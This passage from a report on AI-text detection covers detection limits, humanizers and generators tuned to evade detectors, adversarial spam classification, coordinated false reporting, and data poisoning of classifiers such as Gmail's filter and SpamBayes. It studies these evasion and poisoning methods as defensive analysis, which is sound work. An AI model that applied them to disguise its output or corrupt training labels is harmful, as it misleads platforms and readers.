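In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept the bound but argue that detection is still possible with enough text, unless the distributions of human and AI text are identical, because small differences in single sentences add up over many sentences. The amount of text needed grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the distance between the distributions for a single sample, so halving that distance quadruples the text needed.

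Suppose some turn of phrase appears in 55% of AI sentences and 45% of human ones, and nothing else separates them. TV for one sentence is then 0.1. If sentences are independent, a detector that counts the phrase and keeps its false positive rate at 1% would perform roughly as follows:

| Text | Sentences | AI text caught |
|---|---|---|
| Short comment | 1 | 1% |
| Ordinary post | 10 | 4% |
| Long article | 100 | 38% |
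| Account's history | 400 | 95% |

The general bound allows 11% for the short comment, but this detector can't reach that because the phrase is also common in sentences people write.

The reply therefore helps little with a single comment. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, makes the same point about a student's essay, that the many-samples result gives no useful guarantee when TV is small and there is only one document.

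A long article provides more evidence, but its sentences share a subject and an author, so later sentences partly repeat the evidence in earlier ones. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their proof to sentences that are not independent and find that the detector then needs more text. If the 100 sentences in the example held only as much evidence as 25 independent ones, the detector would catch about 9% of AI articles instead of 38%.

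Human-like passages in an AI text also weaken the evidence. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) proves a bound on the chance of error that shrinks as the amount of text multiplied by (1 − α)² grows, where α is the human-like share. If half the text is human-like, the detector needs four times as much text for the same guarantee as when none of it is.

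The argument applies best to an account's history, and Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a Twitter account is a bot. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) likewise calls the impossibility result too pessimistic because it ignores the number and length of the available texts. But the mathematics assumes that all the samples come from the same source. Many people use a model for only some of their posts, or started using AI only last year, so strong evidence that an account uses AI doesn't show which of its posts are AI-written.

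Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on texts by older models. When a simple classifier received two independent passages from the same source instead of one, its AUROC rose from 73% to 97%. If scores followed bell curves, a second equally informative passage would raise AUROC to only about 81%, so the paired set-up probably helped in some other way too.

### How far apart human and AI writing are now

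The bound doesn't give the size of TV for any real model. Sadasivan and colleagues concede that estimating it from samples is extremely difficult because the number of possible texts is astronomical. They calculated it exactly for artificial three-token sequences. For GPT-2, a 2019 model, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared sequences of groups instead of words. In both cases TV fell as the models grew. But grouping tokens discards information, so the GPT-2 figures can be lower than the true distance but not higher.

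A detector's test results provide a minimum for TV. As Garland explains, if a classifier has accuracy *a* on equal numbers of human and AI texts, then

TV ≥ 2*a* − 1,

apart from sampling error. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram flagged no human passages and missed at most 2.7% of the AI-written ones, which puts TV at about 0.97 or more for those passages. Even crude measurements can establish a considerable distance. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, a linear classifier that used only 14 features of style was over 90% accurate for seven of eight models, so TV was at least 0.8. For the eighth, gpt-oss-120b, it was 79% accurate, which implies a TV of at least 0.59.

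A detector's poor results don't show the limit for all detectors, because that detector may simply be bad. Pangram missed most of the abstracts rewritten by Muse-Glimmer in Nakajima and Mizuno's test, but detectors trained on the right model version typically caught almost all such rewrites.

The prediction that better models will write more like people is also doubtful. GPT-2 was trained only to predict web text, so a larger version imitated that text better. Companies also train today's chatbots to give answers that users prefer, which can make a model more useful even if it doesn't reproduce the range of human writing. Pangram did not find newer models harder to detect in general. Most detectors therefore seem to perform well below the theoretical limit on ordinary output of a few hundred words. The limit probably matters more for very short comments and for text from models deliberately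 trained to write like people.

### Writers who resemble AI

Both sides of the 2023 debate compare AI writing with a single distribution of human writing. Schnell objects that no such distribution exists, because a schoolchild in an exam, a novelist and a scientist working in a second language write very differently. AI writing also varies with the model and the prompt. A detector can therefore separate one pair of human and AI distributions almost perfectly and fail on another.

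More text makes the detector more likely to wrongly flag a person whose own style resembles AI writing. If a writer uses the turn of phrase from the earlier example in 55% of her sentences, as the AI does, a detector given 400 of her sentences will wrongly flag her about 95% of the time.

Garland calculates what such people mean for a detector's error rate. If a share π of writers are within a distance δ of AI writing, then

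average false positive rate ≥ π × (true positive rate − δ).

In Garland's example, 10% of students have writing within a distance of 0.05 of AI writing, and the detector catches 80% of AI essays. It must then wrongly flag at least 7.5% of human essays on average. If a university required a false positive rate of at most 1% for *every* student, and even one student's writing were at a distance of 0.05, its detector could catch no more than 6% of AI essays.

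The inequalities are sound, but Garland chose the numbers for illustration and says nobody has measured π or δ. Recent results suggest that 10% is far too high for long English texts. Pangram wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of the older admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied. If it catches 90% of AI-written essays of that kind, then by the formula at most about one applicant in 850 can be within 0.05 of AI writing. If the same limit applied to LinkedIn's 1.3 billion registered users, it would still allow for over a million such people, who would be wrongly flagged far more often than the average error rate suggests.

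The limit depends on the evidence the detector receives. Watermarks can change it by making AI text more distinctive. Schnell also points out that a teacher can question a student about an essay and choose each question based on the last answer, whereas a detector must work with a fixed text.

### What counts as AI-written?

The calculations so far assume that each text has one source, but many posts have two. Schnell describes one writer who asks a model only to correct the grammar, another who writes every sentence from a model's outline, and a third who gives a model the argument, gets a draft back and rewrites every paragraph. The ideas, structure, wording and revisions can each come from a different source. Anyone assigning a yes-or-no label has to base it on one of these or combine them.

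Schnell's own paper is an example. GPT-5.6 Pro proposed early structures and generated parts of early drafts, and Schnell then rewrote most sections. The paper would probably count as human-written if the rule is based on who wrote most of the final wording, and as AI-written if it is based on whether a model helped draft it. A perfect record of how the paper was made would not settle which rule to use.

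Researchers disagree about what counts as AI-written text. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, cite one definition that includes any text a machine "produced, modified, or extended", and another that covers only coherent, grammatical and relevant content generated by a language model. They argue that disputes about whether detection is possible come largely from different assumptions about how much people edit the text and how they use the detector. That explains part of the disagreement, but human and AI writing would still overlap even if everyone used the same definition.

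A detector's apparent accuracy also depends on the definition of AI text. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) tested Pangram on a mixture of human, AI-edited and fully AI-generated texts. Its accuracy was 80.7% when any AI editing counted as AI, and 92.3% when only fully generated texts did. The researchers adjusted the threshold for each definition, from 0.001 to 0.998, but used the same detector and texts. A text in which a model has corrected two commas is almost identical to a human one, so counting it as AI increases the overlap between human and AI texts.

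### Measuring the amount of editing

Thai and colleagues, some of whom work at Pangram, built EditLens to estimate how much a model has changed a human text. They distinguish two kinds of mixed writing. If a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, each word has a clear author. If a model paraphrases a person's paragraph, every sentence expresses the person's ideas in the model's words, so labelling each word "human" or "AI" makes no sense.

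To train EditLens, the researchers collected 303 editing instructions, such as "Fix any mistakes" and "Make it more descriptive", and had models apply them to human texts. They measured how much each edited version differed from its original. One method compares numerical representations of the two texts' meaning. Another calculates the share of phrases in the edited version that have a close match in the original. EditLens learns to predict this difference from the edited version alone, since a platform rarely has the original.

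Three experienced readers compared pairs of edited texts and chose the more heavily edited one. Excluding pairs that readers called a tie, agreement among them and either measure was about 0.67, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance. The measures therefore capture much of what people mean by heavy editing, but they depend on choices about what to count. If a model deletes half of a post, the phrase-matching method records no change. Neither method counts a model's contribution when it wrote an outline that a person then turned into prose.

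Like a yes-or-no label, a graded score can't recover a text's editing history. The same final paragraph might be a light edit of a good draft or a complete rewrite of a bad one, and EditLens would give both the same score. At best, it can predict the average editing level. If nine in ten such paragraphs had an editing level of 0.1 and the tenth had 0.9, the ideal score would be 0.18, which is wrong for all ten.

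*MixDetect* estimates how much each word was edited, and it is better at finding edits than at judging their size. Its AUROC for locating edited words was 0.885, but for replaced words, its estimates of the size of the change had a correlation of only 0.384 with the measured size. When researchers asked a model for heavier polishing, MixDetect mostly detected more changed words, and its estimate of the size of each change stayed fairly steady. It ranked different versions of the same text in the same order as EditLens in 97.9% of comparisons, but this is weak independent support for either system because MixDetect was trained on EditLens's data.

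Edited text may not lie halfway between human and AI writing. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint* found that fully generated texts had a more varied vocabulary than human texts and higher entropy (more evenly spread word use). Editing a human text increased the variety slightly but lowered the entropy. A detector trained on edited examples, such as EditLens, can learn this pattern. If a detector was trained only on human and fully generated texts, a score of 0.5 may only reflect uncertainty, and a platform should not read it as "half written by AI".

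## What happens when text generators are tuned to beat the detector?

Once a detector's score determines how many people see a post, authors have a reason to lower that score, and they can often do so without improving the post. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) connect this to Goodhart's law, the idea from financial policy that a measure is no longer good once it becomes a goal. The contest that Roy and colleagues ran did not have this problem, because the generators had produced all the texts beforehand and could not be adjusted to a detector.

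AI-written posts can evade a platform's detector in three ways. A company may update its model and happen to remove the signs the detector relies on. Writers and toolmakers may read a published list of signs and avoid everything on it. Or someone may deliberately tune a generator or a humanizer to evade the detector. All three look like a fall in AI-written posts in the platform's figures, which is one reason to be cautious about LinkedIn's 40% figure.

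### Model updates

A detector can fail without anyone trying to evade it, as some of Nakajima and Mizuno's did when the vocabulary changed with GPT-5.

Older detectors can rate human text as more machine-written than AI text. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) had GPT-6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite rewrite 38 passages that two US agencies had published in 2026. They then ran Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which both measure how predictable a text is, on the originals and the rewrites. The AUROC was 0.37 for Binoculars and 0.39 for Fast-DetectGPT, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. In more than 60% of random pairs of one original and one rewrite, each detector rated the human original as more machine-written.

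Inverting the scores would help with these passages but not in general. When the researchers added 54 passages rewritten by older models, the AUROC rose to 0.54 and 0.57. A feed contains posts from both old and new models, so the scores would not work well whether or not they were inverted.

The test was unusual because the researchers had told the models to write in a stereotypical AI style, full of hedges and abstract nouns. Some of the human originals may also have had AI help. The researchers ruled out differences in line breaks but could not explain the result. Still, a detector's accuracy can vary a lot between models of the same period. In *Triospect*, Bao, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested Fast-DetectGPT on a mixture of plain and humanized texts, and its AUROC was 0.49 for GPT-4o and between 0.72 and 0.78 for five other models.

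### Lists of signs

Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a guide to the signs of AI writing to help them find AI-written contributions. It covers generic phrasing, exaggerated claims of importance, a lack of concrete detail, a promotional tone and words such as "delve" and "pivotal". Tech Brew's *AI can write fast, but sounding human is harder* (2026) reported that Humanizer, a plugin for Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, uses the guide as a list of things for the chatbot to avoid.

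People change their writing habits too. FlowingData's *signs of ai writing on wikipedia* (2025) quotes the guide's caution that em dashes are most useful as a sign of AI writing in combination with other signs. The blogger suspected that he had been using more commas lately.

Suppose a sign appears in 40% of AI-written posts and 10% of human-written ones. Finding it multiplies the odds that AI wrote the post by four. If a list makes the sign well known and the shares fall to 12% and 6%, finding it only doubles the odds. The sign also becomes more dangerous for people who never read the list, because humans wrote a larger share of the posts that contain it. If AI wrote 10% of all posts, humans wrote 69% of the posts with the sign before the change and 82% afterwards.

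Published lists of AI giveaways weaken detection by a reader who counts em dashes more than detection by a trained classifier, which weighs many features at once. Avoiding known giveaways doesn't reliably fool good readers either, as Russell and colleagues' experts showed with articles from a model instructed to do so.

Honest writers also use lists of AI-writing patterns. The software company Dynatrace's style guide, *How to remove AI-writing patterns from content*, advises its writers to replace "a significant improvement" with something like "40% faster query execution". That makes the sentence better if the writer has measured the speed, so keeping such lists secret would deprive honest writers of useful advice.

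### Humanizers and tuned generators

Humanizers are a small industry. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) studied 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools for Pangram. Most of the vendors targeted students, and some targeted marketers who publish hundreds of blog posts and want them to rank in search engines. Some of the tools were ordinary language models instructed to rewrite the text. Public leaderboards now compare humanizers every month using scores from five to seven commercial detectors, so detector scores have become a selling point for humanizers.

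*Residuals of Humanity* (Tommasel and Rodriguez, 2026) describes a model tuned for a 2026 competition to evade unseen detectors. Tuning against a stand-in detector raised the share of the model's texts that evaded it from 1.5% to 98.5%, partly by simplifying the language. The gain carried over only partially to other detectors.

Commercial humanizers are much less consistent. Wang and colleagues examined the October 2026 results for 11 humanizers. Seven commercial detectors scored each tool's output on a scale where 1 means certainly human, and the average score per tool ranged from 0.13 to 0.96.

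Light rewriting can make AI text easier to detect. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) used a small language model to rewrite ChatGPT answers from two collections and tested five detectors on each. After light rewriting, the AUROC rose in nine of the ten comparisons, probably because the rewriting model added traces of its own. Heavier rewriting lowered the AUROC in most comparisons, but on one collection it stayed at or above 0.857 for every detector. The answers came from an older version of ChatGPT, and current humanizers are likely to evade detection better than the small model did.

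Text can pass a detector without becoming more like a person's writing. In Karr and colleagues' experiment, Pangram and GPTZero both missed over 96% of the humanized AI texts. Humanizing reduced the share of long and academic words, made the vocabulary less varied, and lengthened the average abstract from 180 words to 229. Tommasel and Rodriguez's tuned model also used a narrower vocabulary.

Humanizing usually makes the prose worse. Masrour and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the more fluent version of passages before and after humanizing. It chose the humanized version 26% of the time for the best group of tools and 3% for the worst.

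Humanizers also introduce errors. Wang and colleagues checked whether each tool preserved numbers, names and quoted phrases. Depending on the tool, 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any of these had at least one altered or dropped. Many of the quoted phrases were only sample wording, which a tool can change without making the text false. For numbers and names alone, the range was still 11% to 58%. Each tool had only about 20 such documents, so the figures for individual tools are rough.

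Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.46 between how well tools evaded detectors and the share of details that survived. The confidence interval ran from −0.65 to 0.08, so the evidence doesn't establish that tools that are better at evasion preserve fewer details. Either way, an author who posts under their own name may be hurt more by a wrong sales figure than by a smaller audience.

### What defenders can recover

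The most direct defence is to train the detector on humanized text. Masrour and colleagues ran both human and AI documents through humanizers and kept the original labels, so that the classifier would learn to ignore the humanizer's effects. At the default threshold, it caught 97% of humanized AI essays, up from 73%, but its false positive rate rose from 0.27% to 3.4%.

That is a poor trade-off for a platform where few people use humanizers. Suppose AI wrote 100,000 of a million posts, and 10,000 of those went through a humanizer. At these rates, the retrained detector would catch about 2,400 more AI-written posts but wrongly flag about 28,000 more human-written ones. Both versions caught all the AI essays that had not been humanized, so retraining brought no improvement there to offset the errors. When the researchers set both versions to a false positive rate of 5%, the retrained one caught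 98.3% of the humanized essays and the original caught 95.7%. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from flagging more text of every kind.

Pangram's researchers also tuned a humanizer against their own detector, which still caught 93% of the resulting texts without further training. The other 7% evaded it, compared with 98.5% in the 2026 competition, but the two results are hard to compare. The competitors targeted a smaller detector, while Pangram had already trained its detector on humanized text. Pangram's team also tried only once to beat its own detector, and an outsider might try more times.

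Detectors trained against humanizers also go out of date. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on humanized government texts, including RADAR, which researchers had trained against a paraphrasing model in 2023. At a false positive rate of 5%, RADAR caught 5% of the humanized texts, no more than random flagging would have.

Retraining on current examples can restore most of the lost accuracy. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, detectors trained on the right model version typically missed almost nothing. The humanizer that Karr and colleagues used defeated Pangram and GPTZero in their August 2026 paper, but on the October leaderboard the seven detectors gave output from the humanizer's maker an average "human" score of only 0.13. Detector companies may have retrained in between, or the difference may come from the tool's settings and the kind of text.

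Look-alike letters from other alphabets and invisible characters can confuse a detector without a reader noticing, but there is a simple and nearly complete remedy. *DeBERTa-ConPara* converted such characters back to ordinary ones before scoring a text, which raised detection from 11% for look-alike letters and 1% for invisible characters to 97% for both. Cleaning the training data in the same way was a mistake, because it turned the altered examples into duplicates and left the detector with nothing to learn from them. Cleaning texts before scoring helped against only two of the twelve kinds of attack tested, and adding paraphrased texts to the training set brought no improvement.

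Bao and colleagues reasoned that humanizers change how a text expresses its ideas more than the ideas themselves. Their system, Triospect, has a language model write a simplified version that keeps the content and another version that keeps the style but changes the topic. An existing detector scores the original and both versions, and a statistical model combines the three scores.

Humanizing the AI texts cut Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.913 to 0.627, and Triospect raised it back to 0.850. The recovery was smaller at a false positive rate of 1%. Fast-DetectGPT caught 81% of the AI texts before humanizing and 31% afterwards, while Triospect caught 44% of the humanized texts. A platform that needs few false positives would therefore still miss more than half of them. Triospect also took about two seconds per text instead of 0.2, which would add a lot of computing time for a platform that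 checks millions of posts.

Using several detectors at once makes evasion harder if the detectors rely on different signs. In Wang and colleagues' test, humanizing the texts lowered the AUROC of Jev, a general model that chooses between described options, from 0.943 to 0.864. The same rewriting raised the AUROC of Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT to between 0.65 and 0.69. Jev was still the best of the five detectors, but at a threshold of 0.5 it misclassified 24% of the human originals as AI.

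Sometimes a second detector adds very little. In Karr and colleagues' test on recent abstracts, Pangram caught 3.4% of the humanized AI texts and GPTZero caught 3.9%, so together they cannot have caught more than 7.3%. Wrong flags also accumulate as detectors are added, as they did when Nakajima and Mizuno combined 23.

### Telling authors their result

Honest authors who have lost readers need to know why, and LinkedIn's notice partly meets that need. But evaders can also learn from the notice that their last attempt failed, or take its absence as a sign that the attempt worked.

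An evader can learn more from a score than from a yes-or-no verdict. A verdict carries at most one bit of information, while a whole-number score from 0 to 100 can carry up to log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. A score also lets the evader see partial progress, such as a drop from 92 to 85 after an edit, even if the platform flags both versions.

Faster results also make it easier to tune a generator against the detector. A tool that scores unpublished drafts could return a hundred results in an hour, while someone who learns the outcome only after publication gets one per post. LinkedIn's notice is slow and also depends on readers' feedback, so it is a poor guide to the classifier itself.

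Complete secrecy would not solve the problem. Hardt and colleagues note that details of a classifier may leak and that outsiders can often work them out from its decisions. People who post on LinkedIn, for example, can see how many views each post gets, and anyone can buy access to a commercial detector and use it as a rough substitute. Secrecy probably slows determined evaders, but it also leaves honest authors unsure what the classifier penalizes.

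The reason a platform gives for flagging a post may matter more than the flag itself. If it tells authors that they use too many em dashes, they can remove them in seconds without improving the post. If it tells them that a post about hiring contains nothing from their own experience of hiring, honest authors know what to add, but dishonest ones have to make something up.

### The theory of adapting to a classifier

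Researchers studied this problem in spam filters long before ChatGPT. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models it as a game between a classifier and an adversary who gains by getting a message through but loses something with each change to it. The adversary disguises a message only if the gain exceeds the total loss. A spammer, for example, won't change an advertisement so much that it no longer sells the product.

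The researchers tested the idea on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. They simulated a spammer who could make up to 20 changes to each message by adding harmless words or replacing words with synonyms. They also built a filter that accounted for such changes by estimating how likely each message was to be a more obvious spam message, disguised with as little effort as possible.

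| Spammer's changes | Spam missed by ordinary filter | Spam missed by adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not tested |
| Adds words | 481 | 93 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

With 20 extra words per message, all the spam got past the ordinary filter. The adversary-aware filter fully offset the effect of the added words and flagged no legitimate messages in that test. But the researchers had given it information that LinkedIn doesn't have: exactly which changes the spammer could make and the penalty for each.

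When both sides kept adapting, the game never stabilized. The spammer added words typical of legitimate messages, then dropped them once the filter learned that they now appeared in spam. The filter then came to treat the words as harmless again, and the spammer went back to using them. A platform that retrains only on recent posts could fall into the same cycle, which is a reason to keep old examples in the training set. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, studied whether such a repeated game can reach an equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its strategy alone.

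Hardt and colleagues give the problem a simpler form. A "Jury" publishes a classifier *f*, which gives +1 to an item it accepts and −1 to one it rejects. A "Contestant" who starts with item *x* may turn it into *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*), and chooses *y* to maximise

*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*).

The Contestant gains 2 from being accepted instead of rejected, so they change their item whenever an acceptable version carries a penalty of less than 2. The Jury tries to classify people by their original items, knowing that they will make these changes.

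Suppose posts have scores from 0 to 100, and those that start above 50 are worth reading. Passing the classifier is worth $5 to an author, and cosmetic changes cost $0.50 for each point they add. If the platform sets the cut-off at 50, authors will pay $4.50 to lift a post from 41 to 50. If it moves the cut-off to 60, only authors whose posts started above 50 can afford to reach it. The classifier sorts the posts correctly again, but authors whose posts started between 50 and 60 now spend up to $5 on changes that do nothing for their readers. Those who don't know about the cut-off or refuse to make the changes lose their audience.

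Now suppose a new tool lowers the cost to $0.05 a point. Almost any post can then reach any cut-off for less than $5, so moving the cut-off no longer helps. Language models can rewrite text cheaply, which has probably had this effect on detection by style.

For costs with this simple structure, Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy. For costs in general, they prove that finding even a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption, it is also intractable to find a local optimum, meaning a classifier that no small adjustment would improve. These results concern the worst case, and a platform may still do well on the posts it gets.

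### Is it safer to judge substance?

LinkedIn says it wants to find posts without substance, whoever wrote them. Targeting substance seems to offer a way out of the contest between generators and detectors. An author can pass a detector of AI writing by disguising the wording, but readers then get the same empty post, perhaps with a wrong number in it. To pass a classifier of substance, the author would have to write something worth reading. Such a classifier should also not flag a thoughtful post that a model had polished.

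That is a good argument if the classifier measures substance, but it may only measure signs that usually accompany substance. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that selects students by the number of books in their parents' home, which correlates strongly with success at school. Once parents know the rule, they can fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

Precise figures and personal stories on LinkedIn could become unreliable evidence of real work or experience. An engineer who has run the benchmark can truthfully write "40% faster query execution", but a language model can write it about a product that doesn't exist, without the week of work the true figure may have taken. A classifier that sees only the post can't distinguish the two.

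Suppose 80% of good posts and 20% of empty posts contain a concrete example. A rule that flags every post without one catches 80% of the empty posts and wrongly flags 20% of the good ones. Then people who post empty content learn the rule and have a model invent examples, until 90% of their posts contain one. The rule now catches only 10% of the empty posts and still flags 20% of the good ones, which is worse than flagging posts at random. Readers are also worse off, because false stories have replaced the platitudes in the empty posts.

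LinkedIn's classifier probably measures both substance and style, since the company relies on its editors' judgements of quality but has also targeted stock phrases. Even with perfect labels, the classifier may not learn what the editors had in mind. If most of the generic posts in the training set share a style, that style may be the easiest thing for it to learn. Triospect's content score estimates whether the ideas still look machine-written after simplification, not whether they have substance, so an original and useful idea from a model could count against a post.

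To test how much its classifier depends on style, LinkedIn could take a sample of flagged posts and rewrite half of them in a different style without adding information. It could add real information from the authors to the other half without changing the style. Editors who did not know how each post had been changed would then rate them all. If the new style improved the classifier's scores as much as the new information did, but the editors preferred only the posts with more information, the classifier would be responding to style. LinkedIn would have to repeat the test as authors adapted, and its editors would need a way to check facts, since a convincing invented story could fool them too.

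## How can a detector or a report button be misused?

People can use detectors and report buttons against honest writers. Readers can report a post because they disagree with it, either alone or as an organized group, and anyone can present a detector's score as proof that a writer cheated. Journalists have documented many disputed accusations and a few that are demonstrably false. Critics have warned that groups could coordinate to abuse LinkedIn's button, as groups have done with reporting tools on other networks.

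### Reports made out of dislike

Waldemar Ingdahl, senior communications officer at the Institute for Futures Studies, raised the main objection directly with LinkedIn's Hari Srinivasan. According to O'Sullivan, Ingdahl told *Inc.* that the real challenge was keeping people's trust that reports reflect a post's quality, rather than its popularity, disagreement with its author or coordinated reporting. He called this a governance problem as much as a technical one.

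LinkedIn's button makes the confusion more likely because LinkedIn treats a click as evidence about the post, while users can have other reasons to click. The person who clicks is likely to see less from that author, so anyone who finds the author irritating has a sensible reason to use the button. That does no harm in their own feed, but it can make the evidence misleading because the click doesn't record their motive.

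Disagreement can distort the count even if nobody plans it. In the earlier example, readers reported 5% of the AI-written posts they saw and 1% of the human-written ones, and a report rate above 3% meant that a post was probably AI-written. Suppose a person writes a post about immigration, half of its readers disagree, and one in 20 of those clicks the button out of annoyance. Those clicks add 2.5 percentage points to the usual 1%, which brings the post's report rate to 3.5%, above the 3% threshold.

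Srinivasan's statement later in August partly answers Ingdahl. He said LinkedIn weighs many signals together and has safeguards "to help prevent individual feedback from being used to unfairly target other members". Social Media Today gives no details of the safeguards. The wording fits one member with a grudge better than 50 members acting together. Reports from 50 members would look like the broad agreement that LinkedIn says it needs before it reduces a post's reach.

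Suppose 1,000 people see a human-written post, each has a 1% chance of reporting it, and the platform down-ranks any post that at least 3% of viewers report. If the viewers decide independently, the chance that the post gets the 30 reports needed is about one in five million. If 20 of them have agreed to report the post whatever it says, they need only ten more reports from the other 980 viewers, and they will get them slightly more than half the time.

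An author with a small audience is easier to attack. If only 100 people see a post, three reports are enough to reach the cut-off. Two colluding accounts then need one more report from another reader, which they will get about 63% of the time. Without them, the post would have an 8% chance of reaching the cut-off.

Several reports are more convincing than one because they are assumed to be independent, which is not true when the reporters collude. Twenty accounts that report on one person's instruction provide at most as much evidence as a single report, and none if that person chose the target out of dislike.

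People have long filed malicious reports on social media, alone or in coordinated groups. In 2014 Facebook suspended the accounts of many drag performers under its rule that members use their real names. Chris Cox, a Facebook executive, apologised and said that one person had reported several hundred of the accounts as fake. In December 2021 Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam that targeted activists and other critics of the government. Its members filed hundreds of complaints against some targets and thousands against others. Some set up fake accounts in a target's name, then reported the real account as the impostor.

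Those reporters wanted Facebook to remove accounts, which is harsher than down-ranking posts but easier for the author to notice. An author whose post reaches 80 people instead of 800 may assume that it was dull.

Attackers may not need to recruit people either. O'Sullivan reports that LinkedIn blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts every day, and software that can post a comment could probably also click a report button. Such accounts can find a new target quickly. Rogelberg reports that the link-sharing site Digg noticed spammers within hours of launching a test version. They were drawn by the weight Google still gave to links from the site. Digg shut down its app in March 2026 because it could not control the bots.

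### Corrupted training data

False reports do more lasting damage if a platform trains its classifier on them. A classifier trained on reports from a coordinated campaign against one post may keep flagging similar posts by people the attackers weren't targeting. Security researchers call this data poisoning. An attacker might use it to make the classifier flag a group's writing or let the attacker's own spam through.

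Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in 2018 that some of the most advanced spam groups had reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. He counted at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

An attacker can also make a filter block legitimate mail, as Blaine Nelson and colleagues showed in 2008 with SpamBayes, a filter that learns how often each word appears in spam and in ordinary messages. They filled their attack emails with a large part of the dictionary. After SpamBayes was trained on these emails as spam, it treated everyday words as suspicious and blocked so much legitimate mail that it became unusable. The attackers needed to control only 1% of the training messages. In a more selective version, they used words likely to appear in one message, such as a rival company's bid for a contract,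 so that the filter would block that message.

An attack on a small group could need a much smaller share of the data. Suppose a platform trains on a million posts, and 1,000 of them contain a phrase that hardly anyone uses outside one profession. Honest reports have already led to 50 of the 1,000 being labeled "slop". If attackers get another 451 labeled the same way, most of the training posts with that phrase will be labeled "slop", although the attackers have changed less than 0.05% of all the labels. If the platform requires three reports per post, 50 accounts could do this with about 27 reports each. The classifier would still use the rest of each post, and labels from editors would dilute the effect, so the phrase alone might not be enough to get a post classified as slop. But the developers would see almost no change in the classifier's overall accuracy.

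Getting slop past LinkedIn's classifier would be less direct than the Gmail attacks, because members can use the button to report a post as slop but not to vouch for it. Attackers would have to like and comment on their own posts and hope that LinkedIn counts this engagement as a sign of quality. Kagi does accept reports that a page is *not* slop, but its reviewers check them first.

Substack scans for AI text using Pangram's detector, and writers can dispute the results. *Why I won't be using Pangram AI scoring* argues that each dispute gives Pangram more data for improving its models, though this is unconfirmed. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, disputes the broader complaint that the tool "vacuums up" writers' data, according to CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026). If Pangram trained on disputes without checking them, people who post AI-written text could contest correct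 results and train the detector to miss it.

The case for concern about classifiers of AI-written text therefore rests mainly on these precedents. O'Sullivan and Social Media Today describe LinkedIn's safeguards and a risk to its button, but neither reports an attack. Outsiders would struggle to spot one because LinkedIn doesn't publish the reports or the labels it derives from them.

### Substack's scan and the "witch hunt"

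Accusing a writer takes less effort than corrupting a classifier. On 21 July 2026 the newsletter platform Substack gave its readers a button that checks a text for AI writing. McPhee (2026), in *Substack promotes human content with 'scan for AI' feature*, describes how readers open a menu, choose "scan for AI text" and get an estimate from Pangram as a percentage. The scan works on posts, notes, replies and comments of more than 100 words that appeared after the launch. Only the person who requests the scan sees the result.

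Substack's chief executive, Chris Best, announced its AI detection tool in a post titled "Against Claudefishing". The Next Web's *Substack adds AI detection to fight ‘Claudefishing’* explains the term as the moment when a reader learns that a post they admired for its human voice came from a bot. Best objected to readers giving their attention to something that no person put any thought into, rather than to AI itself. A Substack spokesperson told 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a ‘Witch Hunt’* that the scans don't affect how readers discover posts. Any harm on Substack comes from what readers do with the number the tool gives them, unlike on LinkedIn, where a classifier can shrink an author's audience.

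Writers on Substack can scan their own drafts, add a "How I make this" statement about their use of AI, and report and remove a scan they think is mistaken. They can also disable detection on a post before or after publishing it. Miller (2026), in *This is the Line*, complained that he had to do this for every post because Substack offered no setting for a whole newsletter.

Readers who try to scan a post whose author has disabled scanning see the words "AI detection unavailable". The newsletter Tech Trenches calls this notice "its own kind of verdict", and it is evidence of AI use if people who post AI-written text disable the scan more often than others. If 20% of them do and 5% of everyone else does, the notice multiplies the odds of AI authorship by four. Someone who opts out on principle attracts the same suspicion as someone hiding AI use.

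Substack's AI-detection feature immediately prompted talk of a "witch hunt". Sam Illingworth, a professor who writes a newsletter about using AI thoughtfully, said that the tool makes writers "guilty until proven human". He told Weinreich (2026), in *Substack's new AI-detection feature has divided its community*, that a false positive could cost a writer income, because Substack's readers pay writers directly. Alice Lemee, a ghostwriter, said that a single false accusation could almost irreversibly damage a writer's reputation.

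Other critics expect readers to take even a correct detection as a sign that nobody made an effort. Mack Collier, who has written for 20 years, told his readers that he uses AI because it improves his posts and that he would not apologise for it. Monica Herbet wrote that she supplies the memories, arguments and final judgement herself, and that the presence of AI "does not prove the absence of a human". A perfectly accurate detector would therefore satisfy Lemee but not Collier or Herbet. Substack concedes that the tool cannot measure how much care went into a piece.

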